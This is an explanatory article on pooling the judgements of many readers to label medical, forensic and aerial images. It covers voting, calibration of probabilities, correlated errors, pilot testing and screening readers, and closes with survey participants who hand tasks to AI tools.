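Agreement with colleagues is more useful. Suppose a reader's colleagues are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and errors are independent. A reader who is right 90% of the time agrees with a colleague on 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), while one who is right 60% of the time agrees on only 56%. So an organiser can rank the readers without knowing any of the answers. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues tested this on medical and other data in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) and found that 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out good readers. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.83 for dermatologists but only 0.56 for radiologists.

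Ranking readers by how often they agree with their colleagues depends on most readers being right. On cases that the majority got wrong, the readers who agreed most with their colleagues were no more likely to be right. Readers who share a bad habit could also rank highly by agreeing with each other. Agreement is a reasonable way to find weak readers in a competent group, but it cannot show whether the group is competent.

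### Non-specialists against a specialist

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students write and solve teaching cases. It also analysed 2,069 people who had tried to solve these cases, mostly trainee doctors. The cases allow a comparison with an outside expert, though they are written descriptions of patients, not images.

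Each person gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. To combine the lists, the researchers gave one point to a person's top diagnosis, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on, then added up the points. A list counted as correct if its top three included the case author's diagnosis. By this standard, individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%.

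The researchers then took 166 cases that a specialist in the relevant field had attempted, such as heart cases attempted by a cardiologist. The specialists were right 66.3% of the time. Groups of two people from outside the field were right 77.7% of the time, and groups of nine were right 85.5% of the time.

Two people can help because their lists can complement each other, whereas a yes-or-no vote only shows whether they agree. If one doctor lists a blood clot in the lung second and another lists it first, the clot scores 1.5 in total and may overtake the first doctor's first choice. The scoring also allows three diagnoses, so a group can include the right one without ranking it first. But groups of nine beat individuals by about 20 points even when the researchers allowed only one diagnosis.

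Specialists scored only about two points higher than individual non-specialists, who scored 63.9% on the same cases, so they were a fairly easy standard for a group to match. Perhaps the cases tested general reasoning more than specialist knowledge, or the site's labels matched cases to specialties badly. A group would have more trouble matching a specialist on images where training makes a large difference.

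Researchers have since added AI models to such groups. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that groups combining physicians with the AI models of the time diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups of only physicians or only AI models.

### From test sets to screening clinics

Disease is far more common in test sets than in ordinary screening. A version of the mammogram set that Kurvers and colleagues used had 27 cancers among 155 women, or 17%, and melanomas made up 25% of the skin-cancer set. In the Swedish, English and Norwegian screening programmes studied in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024), only about 5 to 11 women in every 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or before the next round.

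This difference affects the choice of threshold. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, a group that recalls nobody is 99.2% accurate, so a threshold that maximises overall accuracy could be useless. The difference also limits what the mammography study can predict. The radiologists in the test flagged a third of healthy women, whereas readers in the three European programmes flagged only 3.5% to 5.1%, so a group in those programmes could not cut false positives by eleven percentage points.

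Those programmes use two readers for each mammogram, so they show how pooling works in practice. If either reader flags a scan, it usually goes to a third reader or a consensus meeting, although in England a scan flagged by both typically leads straight to a recall. Gommers and colleagues counted a scan as positive for the pair if either reader flagged it, which is the lowest possible threshold.

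| Programme | Cancers flagged by one reader | Cancers flagged by a pair | Healthy women flagged by one reader | Healthy women flagged by a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 63.0% | 70.3% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| England | 78.2% | 83.0% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Norway | 70.2% | 81.6% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

In Sweden and England, the second reader caught only about a fifth of the cancers that the first had missed, and in Norway nearly two-fifths. If the readers' errors had been independent, the pairs would have flagged 86% of the cancers in Sweden, 95% in England and 91% in Norway. Much of the shortfall is probably not the readers' fault, because many of the cancers that both missed were interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that even reviewers who know about the later cancer can see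 it on only 20% to 25% of the earlier mammograms. Gommers and colleagues also did not know which readers could see their partner's decision, so some pairs may not have worked independently.

The consensus meeting can then remove many of the extra false alarms. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites earlier research in which double reading recalled more women than single reading when there was no consensus meeting, and fewer when there was one. But the meeting can also overrule a reader who was right. In two earlier studies, women cleared at a consensus meeting later had more interval cancers than women cleared by both readers.

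A screening programme also has to use all its readers, so it cannot pair only the best ones. Suppose two readers each miss 10% of cancers and two others each miss 40%, independently. If the programme pairs the two strong readers and the two weak readers, the strong pair misses 1% and the weak pair 16%, an average of 8.5%. If it puts one strong and one weak reader in each pair, both pairs miss 4%. Gommers and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated pairings with a model fitted to the real readings. Pairing readers with similar true-positive rates flagged 81.2% of cancers in England, compared with 85.4% for random pairing. Pairing readers with similar false-positive rates was more useful, because it slightly reduced false alarms in all three countries without significantly reducing the share of cancers flagged.

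None of the simulated groups shows how a real team would perform. Wolf and colleagues combined answers from radiologists who did not know their answers would be pooled. People who know that four colleagues will check the same scan may take less care, or may flag more because others can overrule them. Discussion might correct some mistakes that a vote leaves in place, but it might also lead people to defer to a senior colleague who is wrong. Neither the mammography study nor the spine study compared voting with discussion.

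Extra readings also take up experts' time. Wolf and colleagues suggest having two radiologists read every mammogram and bringing in more only if they disagree. Pairs disagreed on 2.3% of scans in Sweden, 3.0% in England and 5.6% in Norway. Even at the Norwegian rate, adding three readers to every disputed scan would mean only about 17 extra readings per 100 women. But the extra readers would never see a cancer that the first two had both missed, so they could not correct those errors.

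## Using untrained readers in place of an expert

Extra expert readings are expensive, so organisers often ask whether a larger number of untrained people could do the same job. Novices have matched experts on some kinds of image and failed badly on others. Condorcet's formula suggests that enough novices could easily match an expert, provided they make independent errors.

### Fingerprints that nearly match

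When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer searches a database for similar prints, and an examiner decides whether any of them came from the same finger. Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020), in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, gave this task to 36 examiners from four Australian police forces and 36 people with no experience of fingerprints. The examiners had worked in the job for an average of 16 years.

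Everyone judged the same 48 pairs of prints. In 24 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. For the other 24, the researchers ran each "crime-scene" print through Australia's national database of about 67 million prints and took the most similar print from a different finger. They knew the true answers because students had left the crime-scene prints on objects at the university.

People had 20 seconds for each of the first 44 pairs. The researchers then simulated majority votes by drawing 2,000 random groups of every odd size from 3 to 35. The table gives the results for single readers and the approximate best results for groups.

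| Readers, with 20 seconds per pair | Matching pairs called a match | Non-matching pairs called a match |
|---|---|---|
| One novice | 71% | 50% |
| One examiner | 71% | 8.5% |
| Group of novices | about 90% | about 50% |
| Group of examiners | about 83% | 1% or less |

Examiners outperformed novices only at rejecting lookalikes, so a test containing only matching pairs would have shown no difference between the groups. Voting did not give novices the ability to reject lookalikes. Among examiners, majority voting removed nearly all the false matches but fewer than half of the missed matches. Following the most confident or most senior examiner also helped, but less than voting did.

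The novices' 50% could mean that they were guessing on every non-matching pair, or that nearly all of them misjudged the same half of those pairs and got the rest right. Adding readers doesn't help in either case.

Tangen and colleagues did not try thresholds other than a simple majority, but a stricter one might have helped. If every pair were typical and errors were independent, requiring 22 votes from a group of 35 novices, instead of 18, would find 89% of matches and wrongly match 9% of the other pairs. That is better than one examiner working at the same speed. However, the pairs were not all typical. Under the same assumptions, a simple majority would find over 99% of the matches, whereas the real groups found about 90%. On two or three of the 24 matching pairs, most novices must therefore have been wrong, and more than 22 people in 35 probably mistook some of the lookalikes for matches.

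Each person also judged four pairs with no time limit. These results need more caution because only three novices and three examiners judged each pair this way. Each pair therefore had only one possible group of three novices and one of three examiners, so each group rate comes from only 24 verdicts. Examiners working alone wrongly matched non-matching pairs in 2 of 72 judgements (2.8%), and their groups never did. But a group with a true error rate of 12% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of judging 24 pairs without a mistake.

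Without a time limit, novices wrongly matched 60% of the non-matching pairs when working alone and 79% (19 of 24) when working in groups of three. The abstract gives the increase as up to 11%, but these figures differ by 19 percentage points. If three independent readers each had a 60% error rate, their majority would be wrong on about 65% of pairs (15 or 16 of 24), so the rest of the increase could be chance. Still, there is no sign that extra time helped novices reject non-matching pairs.

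Time probably didn't help because the novices didn't know what to look for. Examiners compare fine details, such as the places where a ridge ends or splits in two. A novice is more likely to compare the overall pattern, and the non-matching prints came from a database search for similar prints. Novices would probably do much better if the non-matching prints were chosen at random, but police don't need help with those comparisons.

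### Skin lesions

Novices have done much better at sorting close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. Centaur Labs, a company that sells labels for medical images, ran a contest on its phone app DiagnosUs in which people chose among seven diagnoses, including melanoma and an ordinary mole. Erik Duhaime, the company's chief executive, and colleagues published a comparison of the contestants with dermatologists in 2023.

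Over two weeks, 315 people gave about 143,000 answers. Three-quarters of the images they saw were for practice, and the app showed the right diagnosis after each one. The rest came from a test set of 1,511 images, for which the app gave no feedback. Each test image received about 24 answers. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed all the cancers, so their reference labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the photograph.

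A single answer was right 57% of the time, a plurality vote among eight people 75%, and a vote among everyone who saw the image 78%. Centaur Labs' *ISIC*, a case study the company uses as advertising, compares the crowd's 78.1% with 74.7% for dermatologists with more than ten years' experience. ISIC, the archive that supplied the images, was a Centaur Labs customer. The contest cost $1,750 in prizes, or just over a cent per answer.

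Moles made up 60% of the test set, so calling every image a mole would have been more accurate than a typical single answer. But the crowd also scored 78% when all seven diagnoses counted equally, which means it was not just relying on the most common one.

The comparison with dermatologists is less solid because they took part in an earlier study and never competed directly with the crowd. In that study, the 27 most experienced readers averaged 18.8 correct images per batch of 30, or 63%, so the 74.7% presumably comes from a different scoring method. The crowd did better than either figure, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

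These readers also had more training than the fingerprint novices. More than half were medical students, although most had no experience in dermatology. Sixty people supplied 77% of the answers, and each of them had given more than 500, mostly on practice images with feedback. The result is good evidence that motivated people can learn this task quickly, but weaker evidence about people without practice.

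A study without the commercial interest found a smaller benefit. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) used the same seven diagnoses and collected answers from a training website run by the Medical University of Vienna. Groups of eight "nonexperts" were right on 68.5% of images, and single experts on 68.4%. But the study counted anyone with less than ten years' experience of reading such images as a nonexpert. Most of the people who registered were doctors, and 44% of those who registered were dermatologists.

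The groups matched the experts in accuracy but made a different mix of mistakes. When Rinner and colleagues counted only whether a reader chose a cancerous or precancerous diagnosis, groups of eight correctly flagged 77% of malignant lesions and experts 74%. The groups also wrongly flagged 20% of harmless lesions, compared with 14% for experts.

Voting improved the detection of cancer less than it would have if errors had been independent. Individual nonexperts flagged 73% of malignant lesions, and a majority vote among seven independent readers with the same detection rate would flag 91%. Part of the gap arises because people voted on the exact diagnosis, which can split the votes for cancer among three types. The rest probably arises because some malignant lesions looked harmless to most readers.

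The accuracy of untrained readers also depends on what they are asked, even when the images are similar. *The application of crowdsourcing approaches to cancer research*, a 2017 review, describes a project in which volunteers were about as accurate as pathologists at identifying cancer cells and judging how strongly a stain had coloured them. In another project, a crowd could not outperform medical professionals at deciding which of 569 breast biopsies were malignant. Recognising a stained cell depends mostly on what is visible, whereas a diagnosis also depends on knowing which appearances matter. Ørting, Doyle and colleagues (2019) reviewed 57 papers in *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* and suggest that people without medical training may find it easier to label visible characteristics than to make diagnoses.

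### Faces and the choice of expert

Most people have a lifetime's practice with faces, so novices start from a better position than with fingerprints. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that they average 60% to 90% accuracy on laboratory tests in which they judge whether two photographs show the same stranger. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports accuracy of 82% for students and 90% for forensic face examiners on one difficult test of this kind. Seven "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional natural ability with faces, averaged 97%, though the group was so small that its lead over the examiners could be due to chance.

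If three students were each right 82% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 91% of the time, about as accurate as one examiner. A real group would probably need to be larger, because many people misjudge some of the same pairs of faces.

Novices are further behind when they have to pick a face from a list of similar ones. One test was modelled on the work of passport officers, who check the possible matches that face-recognition software suggests. Students scored 46% on it, examiners 69% and super-recognisers 76%. A plurality vote among novices could still find the right face, unless a very close lookalike attracts more votes.

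How a crowd compares with an expert also depends on who counts as an expert. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, staff who review passport photographs scored 48.1% on a similar task, while students scored 47.6% and specially trained examiners scored 69.1%. A crowd that beats the review staff may therefore be worse than a trained examiner.

Training novices to the examiners' level is difficult. According to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, courses lasting hours or days improve face matching by around 6% or not at all. The examiners' advantage seems to come from careful comparison, because White and colleagues (2015) found in *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* that it was greatest when people had longer to look. They also found that combining several examiners' answers gave near-perfect results.

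If experts are scarce, people trained in a related task may be better than novices. *Jack of all trades, master of one* tested 85 examiners of faces, fingerprints and firearms on one another's specialities. The examiners did best in their own field but also outperformed novices outside it.

### Birds and damaged buildings from the air

Aerial photographs are hard to read partly because people rarely see things from directly above. For *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery* (2025), Converse, Lippitt and colleagues had 15 biologists mark the birds in 12 drone photographs from a wildlife refuge in New Mexico. They also cut the photographs into small tiles to make searching easier, and showed each tile to 15 volunteers on Zooniverse, who marked the birds they found. A program treated a cluster of at least five marks as one bird and gave it the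 most common label in the cluster.

The volunteers' pooled count was 91% of the biologists'. The two groups' bird locations matched 81% of the time, and their labels of crane, duck or goose matched 99.4%. Individual volunteers were less reliable, especially with geese, where they agreed with their own group's pooled label only 75% of the time, compared with 94% for biologists. Pooling seems to have removed most of these individual errors. But nobody knew how many birds were there, so the figures measure agreement with biologists, and both groups may have missed the same hidden birds.

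Identifying ducks by species did not work for either group. Volunteers who knew waterfowl found the task unmanageable in early trials, partly because the images were not sharp enough, so Converse and colleagues dropped it from the volunteers' version. The biologists attempted it, but for several common species they agreed only 43% to 56% of the time. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* describes a similar problem with skin lesions. Twenty specialists agreed so poorly on 31 detailed features that the researchers merged the features into six broader ones before giving the task to a crowd. If experts looking at the same image cannot agree, the detail may not be visible, and there is no dependable expert answer for novices to match.

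Image quality may also explain part of the disagreement in a much larger project on damaged buildings. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,128 labels of buildings photographed after hurricanes and other disasters. Nearly all of the 187 labellers were school students, who had about seven minutes of instruction and then 45 minutes of practice with live feedback. One person labelled each image, one reviewer checked it, and a committee made the final decision.

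| Source of image | Width of ground covered by one pixel | First labels that the committee changed | Reviewed labels that the committee changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | about 3 cm | not recorded | 6.9% |
| Crewed aircraft | about 15 cm | 25.3% | 14.1% |
| Satellite | about 30 cm | 37.0% | 20.9% |

The committee changed more labels where the images were coarser, but resolution may not be the only reason. The three sources covered different disasters, and mostly different students labelled them. The committee also worked from images, so the labels it changed were not necessarily wrong.

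A single reviewer helped, mainly by correcting labels the committee would also have rejected. When a reviewer changed a label, the committee kept the new version 83% of the time for aircraft images and 77% for satellite images. Most of the labels the committee later changed were ones the reviewer had left alone. Like the transcribers who could see earlier guesses, reviewers often let an existing answer stand.

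Students in this project never voted independently on the same building, so the project does not show how well a crowd would have done. Compared with the committee, students more often understated damage in aircraft images and overstated it in satellite images, but a large minority of the changes went the other way. This suggests that voting could remove some of the scattered mistakes, but not a tendency that most students share. Manzini and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which 25 people marked objects in aerial images and a majority vote did better than expert review.

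### What novices need to be able to do

A majority vote works only if more than half of the novices are right on most items of each important kind, including the lookalikes. The fingerprint novices met this standard on matching pairs but not on non-matching ones.

The readers must also make their mistakes on different items, since voting cannot help if everyone takes the same clump of grass for a goose. Adding people from other backgrounds may help if they look for different things, but not if the bird is hidden from the camera.

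Both requirements depend on whether the distinguishing feature is visible and whether novices know about it or can learn it quickly. The shape of a crane is visible and easy to explain. Undergraduates have learned to recognise abnormal white blood cells well enough for their pooled answers to beat an expert's. A fingerprint's ridge endings are visible too, but learning which differences matter takes much longer. Teaching would not help with duck markings that the camera did not record.

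### A pilot test

An organiser can check all this before hiring a crowd, using a few dozen items with known answers. Forty-eight is a reasonable start, half real cases and half non-cases. At least a third of the real cases should look harmless, and at least a third of the non-cases should look real. These misleading items should come from the actual work where possible, because artificial ones may fool people for different reasons.

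The known answers should come from something other than opinion, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or fingerprints made for the purpose. Agreement among novices can't replace these, because novices can agree without being accurate. When McNeil and colleagues (2023) asked non-experts to outline areas of skin disease in photographs, closer agreement on an image did not mean a more accurate result.

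Fifteen novices might then read every item separately, with the same instructions and time limit the eventual crowd will have. Several experts should read the same items under the same conditions, which avoids the problem with the dermatologists' score. The table shows imaginary results for the novices.

| Kind of item | Number of items | Single novices right | Items the vote gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
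| Typical real cases | 16 | 85% | 16 |
| Real cases that look harmless | 8 | 55% | 5 |
| Typical non-cases | 12 | 90% | 12 |
| Non-cases that look real | 12 | 35% | 2 |

Overall accuracy rises from 69% for single novices to 73% for the vote. The true-positive rate rises from 75% to 88%, but the false-positive rate also rises, from 38% to 42%, because the vote is wrong on ten of the twelve lookalikes. A larger crowd would probably do no better on the lookalikes.

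The next step is to look at the votes on each failed item. If they split about evenly, the novices probably cannot see the difference, and sharper images or broader categories may help more than extra readers. If 13 of the 15 gave the same wrong answer, they probably relied on the same misleading feature. The organiser can explain that feature and run the test again with new novices and new items. Practice alone may not be enough, since the people in McNeil and colleagues' study did not improve significantly with more photographs and feedback.

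The pilot contains far more misleading items than most real work does, so its overall rates need adjusting. If lookalikes make up only 2% of ordinary non-cases, a crowd that misjudges ten out of twelve lookalikes but no typical non-cases will have a false-positive rate of about 1.7%. That may be acceptable for counting birds. The adjustment doesn't lower the rate in this way for fingerprint work, because the database search is designed to return lookalikes.

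If the crowd finds nearly all the real cases but raises too many false alarms, it can still save experts time by clearing the easy items and passing on the rest. In the breast-biopsy project, professionals also worked faster and more reliably on images that crowd workers had already marked.

A pilot this small can show that a crowd is bad, but not that it is good enough for high-stakes work. Two false positives among 24 non-cases is a rate of 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the crowd would have to classify about 300 non-cases without error, and these would have to be as varied as those it will see in practice.

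## Asking the question, screening readers and choosing how many

Besides running a pilot test, an organiser has to decide how to word the question, which readers to keep and how many to ask about each item. *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on these decisions from a single task. Readers judged from photographs whether white blood cells were blasts, immature cells whose presence in the blood can be a sign of leukaemia.

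### Two experiments with blood cells

The researchers used 549 photographs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, about half of them showing blasts. Three specialists in blood disease had classified the photographs independently, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed, using the agreed answer as the reference label. The three experts are right on every photograph by definition, so the study cannot show a crowd beating them. Leaving out the photographs that divided the experts probably also made the task easier than ordinary laboratory work.

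For the first experiment, they recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Little and colleagues found readers for their blurred passages. Each worker first studied 16 screens, with no time limit. Each screen showed two labelled blasts beside two labelled cells of other kinds. Workers then practised on 24 photographs, seeing the right answer after each. In the test, they judged 120 photographs without feedback, giving a probability from 0% to 100% that each cell was a blast. Twenty of the photographs were gold items, and half of those showed blasts.

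The second experiment recruited 175 users of DiagnosUs, the app behind the skin-lesion contest. Erik Duhaime, who runs the company that makes the app, co-wrote the study. After eight practice photographs, users could judge as many more as they liked over 48 hours. One photograph in three was a gold item, after which the app showed the right answer. The researchers had 97 users answer yes or no and 78 give a probability with a slider.

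The app crowd was more accurate, but its members received continuing feedback, and many were medical students. Comparing the two experiments therefore cannot separate the effects of practice and background.

### Correcting a reader's probabilities

A probability contains more information than a yes or no, but only if the reader uses the numbers sensibly. The online workers' estimates were far too extreme. When they put the chance that a cell was a blast at about 0%, 28% of the cells were blasts, and when they put it at about 100%, only 68% were.

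Epping and colleagues corrected each reader's answers separately, using a formula that works on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The corrected probability *f*(*p*) satisfies

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)}=\alpha\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta$$

α adjusts the reader's confidence, and a value between 0 and 1 makes an overconfident reader's answers less extreme. β shifts all of the reader's answers up or down, so a negative β corrects someone who says "blast" too readily. A program chooses the values of α and β that best predict the true answers to the reader's gold items. If a reader seems to be guessing, both values come out near zero and every answer becomes roughly 50%, so the reader has almost no effect on the decision. A negative α reverses the answers of someone who is wrong more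 often than right.

Suppose three readers look at a cell that is not a blast and put the chance that it is one at 95%, 30% and 35%. The average is 53%, so the crowd wrongly labels the cell a blast. The first reader's answers on the gold items show severe overconfidence, with an α of 0.2 and a β of zero, while the other two readers need no correction. The first reader's 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94. Multiplying by α gives 0.59, or a probability of 64%. The average falls to 43%, and the crowd label becomes correct.

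### Why the crowd improved when its members did not

The correction raised the online crowd's accuracy from 81.6% to 85.1%, with about 74 answers per photograph. On the app, with about 52 answers per photograph, it raised the crowd's accuracy from 88.3% to 96.7%. Individual accuracy hardly changed, going from 65.3% to 65.4% among the online workers and from 68.7% to 68.2% on the app.

The three imaginary readers illustrate one reason. An individual answer counts as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, so the overconfident reader is wrong at both 95% and 64%. But in an average, 64% pulls the crowd towards "blast" much less than 95% does. The correction gives less influence to readers whose accuracy on the gold items does not justify their confidence.

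The other reason matters most on the app, where users leaned towards "blast". Epping and colleagues suggest that people with medical backgrounds would rather raise a false alarm than miss a cancer. Before the correction, the crowd labelled all 150 blasts correctly but only 115 of the 150 other cells. Afterwards it was right on 149 blasts and 141 other cells. When most readers lean the same way, they share an error, but gold items reveal the lean and β removes it from each reader's answers. The correction can't fix the error when a particular non-blast cell looks like a blast to nearly everyone.

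Correcting readers' bias towards one answer can make a crowd much more accurate, even if no individual reader improves. For example, if readers recognise 85% of blasts and 52% of other cells, their average accuracy is 68.5%. Suppose a correction leaves them recognising 68.5% of each. If 51 such readers vote independently, the majority's accuracy rises from about 81% to almost 100%, because the vote on the other cells is no longer close to a coin toss.

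The online workers shared no strong bias, and the correction helped them less. It raised their crowd's accuracy on blasts from 80.1% to 94.5% but lowered it on other cells from 83.0% to 76.3%. This improved overall accuracy because half the cells were blasts. If the same rates held where fewer than about a third of the cells were blasts, the correction would add more mistakes than it removed. An organiser looking for something rare should therefore test the correction on a sample with a realistic share of it, and should not assume that 50% is the right cut-off for the average.

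The correction needed few gold items. Among online workers, crowd accuracy was 82.6% with two gold answers per worker, 84.8% with six and 85.2% with ten, so six gave most of the gain. Two answers were often too few to distinguish a competent reader from a guesser, and the program moved both towards 50%. Six answers give only a rough estimate of one person's skill. The errors probably tend to cancel across 70 or more readers, but a crowd of five would depend more on each estimate.

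The researchers had planned to analyse a different correction and switched to this one after seeing how well it worked. The second experiment makes it unlikely that the result was luck, although it used the same collection of photographs.

Without the correction, asking for probabilities did not help. The app's crowd was right on 88.3% of photographs with uncorrected probabilities and 88.2% with yes-or-no votes, so an organiser who has no gold items may as well ask the simpler yes-or-no question. The experiment doesn't show how well a corrected yes-or-no vote would do. The yes-or-no voters were right on 98.3% of blasts but only 78.0% of other cells, so requiring more than a simple majority to say "blast", as in the quorum rule for mammograms, might have recovered part of the difference. Epping and colleagues report that correcting the crowd's pooled answer also improved yes-or-no labels in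 a companion study.

### How many readers to ask

The app users who answered yes or no were right 69.8% of the time on average. The table compares what Condorcet's formula predicts for such readers with what the researchers measured.

| Answers per photograph | Yes-or-no votes, if errors were independent | Yes-or-no votes, measured | Uncorrected probabilities | Corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
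| 5 | 83% | 78.8% | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| 9 | 90% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 89.0% |
| All (about 62 votes or 52 probabilities) | almost 100% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 96.7% |

The users worked separately, and the researchers formed the smaller crowds by drawing at random from all the answers collected for each photograph. The shortfall in the yes-or-no votes is therefore evidence that users made the same mistakes. Even with all the votes counted, the crowd mislabelled about 35 of the 300 photographs, and 33 of those showed cells that most users mistook for blasts.

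A simple model gives 79%, 82% and 87%, close to the measured figures. In the model, the errors of any two readers have a correlation of about 0.12, and the share of readers who are right varies smoothly from one photograph to another.

A correlation can be turned into a stopping rule. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth:

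$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Here *r* is the average correlation between two readers' errors. The formula follows from the earlier one for the variance of an average, because the average of *k* correlated estimates has the same variance as the average of $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. With *r* at 0.12, five readers are equivalent to 3.4 independent readers, nine to 4.6 and 62 to 7.5. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/*r*, or 8.3, however many readers take part.

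$k_{\text{eff}}$ reaches half of that ceiling with *k* = (1 − *r*)/*r* readers and nine-tenths of it with nine times as many. For the blood cells, those numbers are about seven and 66. A sensible place to stop, at least at first, is therefore around 1/*r* readers per item, which is eight here and would be about three if the correlation were 0.3.

Beyond that point, money is usually better spent on gold items, training or clearer images. Nine corrected probabilities gave slightly better labels than 62 yes-or-no votes. Adding voters also fixes fewer labels per answer as the crowd grows. Going from five votes to nine takes 400 extra answers per 100 photographs and fixes about four labels, or roughly one per 105 answers. Going from nine to 62 takes 5,300 extra answers and fixes five or six, or about one per 950. Epping and colleagues write that labelling projects rarely collect more than ten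 answers per image because accuracy levels off around there. In their own data accuracy kept rising past ten, but too slowly for most projects to pay for the extra answers.

To estimate *r*, an organiser can mark each pilot answer right or wrong and correlate the marks for each pair of readers. Kohli found that estimates of $k_{\text{eff}}$ stabilised after about 200 items, so a pilot of 48 items gives only a rough value. Since a correlation predicts the accuracy of a vote poorly, the organiser should use the crowd's score on the gold items to decide whether the labels are good enough.

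Easy items don't need the full number of readers. If the limit is nine, a program can stop collecting votes as soon as one answer has five, because the remaining readers cannot change the result. When 70% of readers favour one answer, this takes about seven readers on average and saves nearly a quarter of the readings. Projects without such a rule can spread their readers very unevenly. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a project to find faulty images in medical collections, gathered 496,377 yes-or-no votes from 933 people. The average was ten votes per sample, but some samples had only one and others had as many as 225.

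A cell that looks like a blast to nearly everyone gets its five votes faster than a cell that divides people. The organiser can check the gold items to see how often a five-to-nothing vote is wrong, and can send the cells with the closest votes to an expert.

### Screening out careless readers

In the first blood-cell experiment, the researchers discarded the fastest 5% and the slowest 5% of workers, 40 people in all. On the app, they kept only users who had judged at least 200 photographs. Such rules are easy to apply, but speed is a poor measure of care, since a quick reader may be good at the task.

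Gold items measure carelessness more directly when they are easy. Suppose some people click yes or no at random, while conscientious readers are right on 70% of difficult items. With 20 difficult gold items and a pass mark of 13, about 13% of the random clickers pass and 23% of the conscientious readers fail. With ten easy gold items, which conscientious readers get right 95% of the time, and a pass mark of eight, about 5% of the random clickers pass and 1% of the conscientious readers fail. Difficult gold items are still useful for correcting probabilities, because easy ones do not show how a reader behaves when unsure.

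A few random clickers do limited damage. Replacing one of nine independent readers, each right 70% of the time, with a random clicker lowers the majority's accuracy from 90% to 87%. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher estimates that 5% to 10% of data from online participants is probably junk, depending on the platform. At that rate, a crowd of nine would include fewer than one person giving junk data on average.

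Organisers can also screen people before the main job. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only those who gave good answers. For a labelling project, the first study could be the pilot.

### What to pay

The online workers received $1 for a 25-minute session, and 72% of them won a $5 bonus. Their average pay was about $11 an hour, or five cents per usable answer. Each contest on the app offered $125 in prizes, shared among the top twelve users, which is less than a cent per usable answer. These figures exclude platform fees.

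Workers' chance of winning the bonus depended on the probabilities they stated, under a rule that rewards honesty. In the standard version of this rule, the chance is 1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a blast and 0 for anything else. A worker who thinks a blast is 70% likely has a 79% chance of the bonus by saying so and a 70% chance by claiming to be certain. The workers were overconfident even under this rule, so their probabilities still needed the correction.

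A platform with a lower price per answer can cost more per usable answer. If a platform charges three cents per answer and half the answers are usable, each usable answer costs six cents. At five cents per answer with 90% usable, each costs about 5.6 cents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint, compared 5,200 people from ten platforms and found that platforms that recruit their own members charged more but were the most economical once the researchers applied quality thresholds. Prolific, one of these platforms, had an interest in the result because it paid for the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

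### Readers who pass the task to a machine

A reader may also give the work to an AI system and submit its answer. How often this happens depends heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute written survey on two platforms in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm it. They flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted long passages back, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

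Other estimates for Prolific are similar. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people there between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers they had apparently not typed themselves, although the studies had tried to deter this. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory, including the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

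Software that completes the whole task without a person seems to be rarer, but studies disagree about how rare. The preprint that Prolific funded detected it in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The detected answers were poor and looked more like the work of older scripts than of modern AI. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join that study, told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify its claims because outside researchers had no access to the detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another 2026 preprint, used different tests on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed them, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

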